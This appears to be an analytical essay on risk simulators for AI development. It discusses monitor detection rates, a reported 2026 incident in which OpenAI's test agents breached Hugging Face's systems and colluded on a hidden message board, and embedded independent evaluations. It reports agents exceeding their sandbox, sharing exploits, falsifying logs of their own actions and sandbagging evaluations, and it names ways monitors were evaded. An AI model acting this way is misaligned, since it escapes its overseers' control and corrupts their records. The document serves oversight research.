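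A catch rate also applies only to activity that the monitor covers. If a monitor covers 99.9% of activity and catches 80% of the harmful actions in it, but half of all potential harm lies in the remaining 0.1%, the monitor catches only 40% of the potential harm. OpenAI had reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, yet its monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident.

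There is even less evidence on how often different checks miss the same problem. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations found no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called "Hacker-Opus", but a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack revealed what they had missed, because the model was strongly inclined to join in. GPT-6 Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform on evaluations in ways that also evaded monitors designed to catch this, so the behaviour got past two checks. We can't estimate from either case how often such overlap occurs.

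Developers do not seem to publish how many candidates they abandon, although OpenAI announced that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In the earlier selection example, a pass after ten failures meant much less than a pass on the first attempt, and an outsider who sees only the released model can't tell which happened. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a rejection, since rewinding a fine-tuning run by a day is a much smaller step than abandoning a model.

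### The Hugging Face incident as a test of the models' structure

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity abilities with fewer safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour for METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used an unauthorised message board, according to Greenblatt's summary of that work (2026).

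Like any simulator in which harm starts at release, the worked example gives this event a probability of zero. The repair is to add a term q·w, where w is the average harm that a faulty model does before release:

expected harm = q·w + q(1 − d)[1 + 10(1 − m) + 100(1 − m)²].

With w = 0 and independent checks, better monitoring of the rollout lowers expected harm to 0.195, and halving the base rate lowers it to 0.31. Each unit of w adds 0.10 to expected harm with better monitoring but only 0.05 with the halved base rate, so halving the base rate ranks first once w exceeds 2.3. A w of 2.3 is equivalent to a 2.3% chance that a faulty model does 100 units of harm during testing, as much as it would do in the last step of the rollout. A better evaluation does not reduce w, and could increase it if the company has to run more dangerous tests.

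Containment should now be ranked with the other interventions. If w is 10, expected harm is 1.62 before any intervention. Better rollout monitoring lowers it to 1.20, containment that halves w lowers it to 1.12, and halving the base rate lowers it to 0.81. EleutherAI's model matches the incident more closely than most of the others because it includes AI work inside the company, but it has no term for damage to outsiders.

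The timeline raises a different problem, because the time to discovery depends on which event counts as discovery. The first unauthorised message appeared on 12 May, during training. An internal team saw some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. Evaluations resumed, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and an OpenAI security alert on 19 July led to the discovery. Discovery took 68 days if measured to that alert, but about two weeks if measured to the first observation by staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

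The single detection rate in most of these simulators therefore combines three events: someone notices the behaviour, someone understands that it is serious, and someone stops the run. If each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has, the fault is stopped only 51% of the time. OpenAI has since changed the last step. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

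OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may overstate how well the monitor would do in the next incident, because OpenAI used hindsight during the investigation to make it better at detecting these particular behaviours.

The agents also shared discoveries, but formulas for rare faults usually treat each run as an independent draw. When one agent's success can spread to hundreds of others, harm may grow faster than the number of runs, and 1,200 runs provide much less evidence than 1,200 independent runs would.

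The misbehaviour was also uneven across tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one the models had solved. A simulator with a single base rate per model cannot show this pattern, which suggests an easy place to intervene. Developers can remove broken tasks or reward a model for stopping and reporting them, which OpenAI says it is now doing more widely. The coding assistant's maker should likewise look first at bugs that the assistant cannot fix.

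One incident shows that w is not zero but gives little information about how large it is. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that model activity had also gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. Even if a court confirms that number, estimating w would also require the number of test runs and the damage in each case.

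### What evaluators inside a developer could measure

Charnock and colleagues' September 2026 paper proposes embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as the developer's own risk-assessment employees. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The staff member found that the monitoring missed the calls agents make to subagents, and that a simple settings change could hide an agent's activity from it entirely. METR considered the second flaw very hard to find without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

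The second, the investigation at OpenAI, covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The evaluators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. The transcripts were missing about 10% of agent activity, and in about 7% of those reviewed, agents had used techniques to falsify the record of their own actions. A detection rate calculated from such logs would be too high if the missing activity was worse than the rest.

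Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to test checkpoints saved during training, because a model may show a tendency halfway through and later learn to hide it. Evaluators could compare the results with the data and tasks used between two checkpoints, and check a random sample of training tasks for any that reward cheating. As with Kalai's simulated environments, finding none in about 300 tasks would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of tasks reward cheating, provided that the evaluators can recognise such a reward. Under METR's proposal for incident investigations, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would also trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs and check whether the planned fix addresses the cause. Such work could begin to supply base rates by training method.

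In deployment, including internal use, evaluators could run automated graders over many transcripts and read a small sample themselves. They could also attack the live monitors, count the flags that later filters discard, and use incident logs to measure how long each fault went unnoticed.

A second review can also help estimate how many harmful sessions the first one missed. Suppose the developer's monitor flags 40 harmful sessions in a sample, the evaluators find 30 in the same sample, and 20 are on both lists. The monitor caught 20 of the evaluators' 30, so its estimated detection rate is 67%, and the sample probably contains about 40/0.67 = 60 harmful sessions. If both reviews tend to miss the same kinds of sessions, the true number is higher and the detection rate lower. Evaluators should therefore use different methods from the developer's, and preferably different models.

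The best source on rejected models is probably the record of deployment decisions, which Charnock and colleagues include among the documents to examine. They recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A simulator also needs to be checked this regularly, because a detection rate measured in March may be wrong by June if the company has changed its monitors.

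### What has followed from the commitments

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with ongoing access, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI. In the difficult talks that followed, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, though Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

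On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far. One of them is Faculty, which is part of Accenture and is paid directly by Anthropic for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already has a joint business group with Anthropic, while a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

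OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names four assessors. The table lists what each could contribute to a simulator.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Agreed work | Quantity it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that tests and monitors missed | Rate of misbehaviour in one run; detection rates |
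| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert oversight in training, tests and internal use | Effect of training incentives; detection rates |
| Transluce | Six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Detection rates; gaps in testing |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Possibly earlier discovery of faults |

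Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also plans to examine whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the evaluations should capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. None of the four projects is set up to count rejected models.

Critics consider this much less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't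 look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself describes METR's scope as narrower than what METR proposed in October.

The restrictions on talking to staff especially affect measurements of time to discovery, because evaluators would learn what an internal team noticed early on mainly from colleagues' messages and conversations. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. These projects may therefore measure detection rates more reliably than discovery times.

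### Can tests of a model predict a deployed system?

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) question whether the measured rates would apply after release. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding (such as prompts, memory and tools) and C is the context, including the users and the people who oversee the system. In their example, a test of the bare model cannot distinguish between two medical assistants built on it, one that answers questions about drug interactions straight away and one that first has to ask about medical history, current medication and allergies.

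An audit of 16 benchmarks found none that scores whether a system helps its users check an answer. The same study included an experiment with three models, four kinds of scaffolding and 180 transcripts. One prompt, which asked for help with checking, raised one model's score to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's. The experiment had only about 15 transcripts per combination of model and scaffolding, and helping users check answers is very different from sabotage. But the result counts against using one correction factor to convert every model's test results into deployment rates.

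OpenAI's investigation provides a stronger example. In a test built after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, when it ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. The worked example uses the same q before and after release. For this fault, a q measured under the evaluation's conditions would greatly overstate the danger to customers, while one measured in the product would make the evaluation itself look safe.

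The argument rules out inference from M alone, but it allows tests in which S and C are close to those of the real product. Replaying real conversations approximates these conditions for familiar uses, and comparing the forecasts with rates after release shows how good the approximation is. A simulator can account for the criticism by giving each stage its own base rate and detection rate, though this means measuring more numbers.

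### Preconditions for using simulations in policy

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) is about policymakers who use language-model agents to imitate human populations. Luo and colleagues set three conditions. Policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, simulate people without their participation, or simulate without accountability. The first two concern communities whose behaviour a simulation is meant to predict, so they apply only weakly to a simulation of model training.

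Luo and colleagues make recommendations about accountability that apply almost unchanged to simulations of AI pipelines. They want the official record to show who commissioned a simulation, who chose the scenarios and what the model cannot capture. They also argue that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. An AI company that simulates its own pipeline has an interest in finding that its present safeguards are enough, and it holds most of the data that could show otherwise. Embedded evaluators could do the validation, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose them. Luo and colleagues warn that a provisional result can become an accepted baseline once it enters the policy record, which could easily happen to a detection rate of 80% that someone assumed for illustration.

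Their other objection is that nobody can observe what would have happened under the policy that was not chosen. This problem is less serious for AI development than for social policy, because a developer can train two small models that differ in one intervention, or restart from a saved checkpoint. But a developer cannot release the same frontier model twice into the same world, so a simulator of the whole path will always be harder to check than its parts.

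### Ranking options without predicting levels

Defenders of simple simulators can reply that choosing between interventions does not require an accurate forecast of harm. As with the base rate, an error that multiplies every option's harm by the same factor does not change how the options compare. In replay, simulators usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly even when they got the rates wrong, which gives this argument some support.

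The level of q still matters for deciding whether to act at all. If q is 1% instead of 10%, better monitoring prevents a tenth as much harm for the same money, and the company may have more urgent things to spend it on.

An error can easily change the ranking if it affects one option more than another, as happens with a shared blind spot, harm before release, or an intervention whose effect changes with model size.

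A developer can test how fragile a ranking is by finding the value of each uncertain quantity at which the order would reverse. For the shared blind spot that value is about 2%, and better monitoring ranks first only below it. If every size from 0 to 15% were equally likely, that would happen only about an eighth of the time. If the developer published these break-even values with the ranking, an outside evaluator could overturn the ranking with a single measurement, without rebuilding the simulator or seeing the rest of the company's data.
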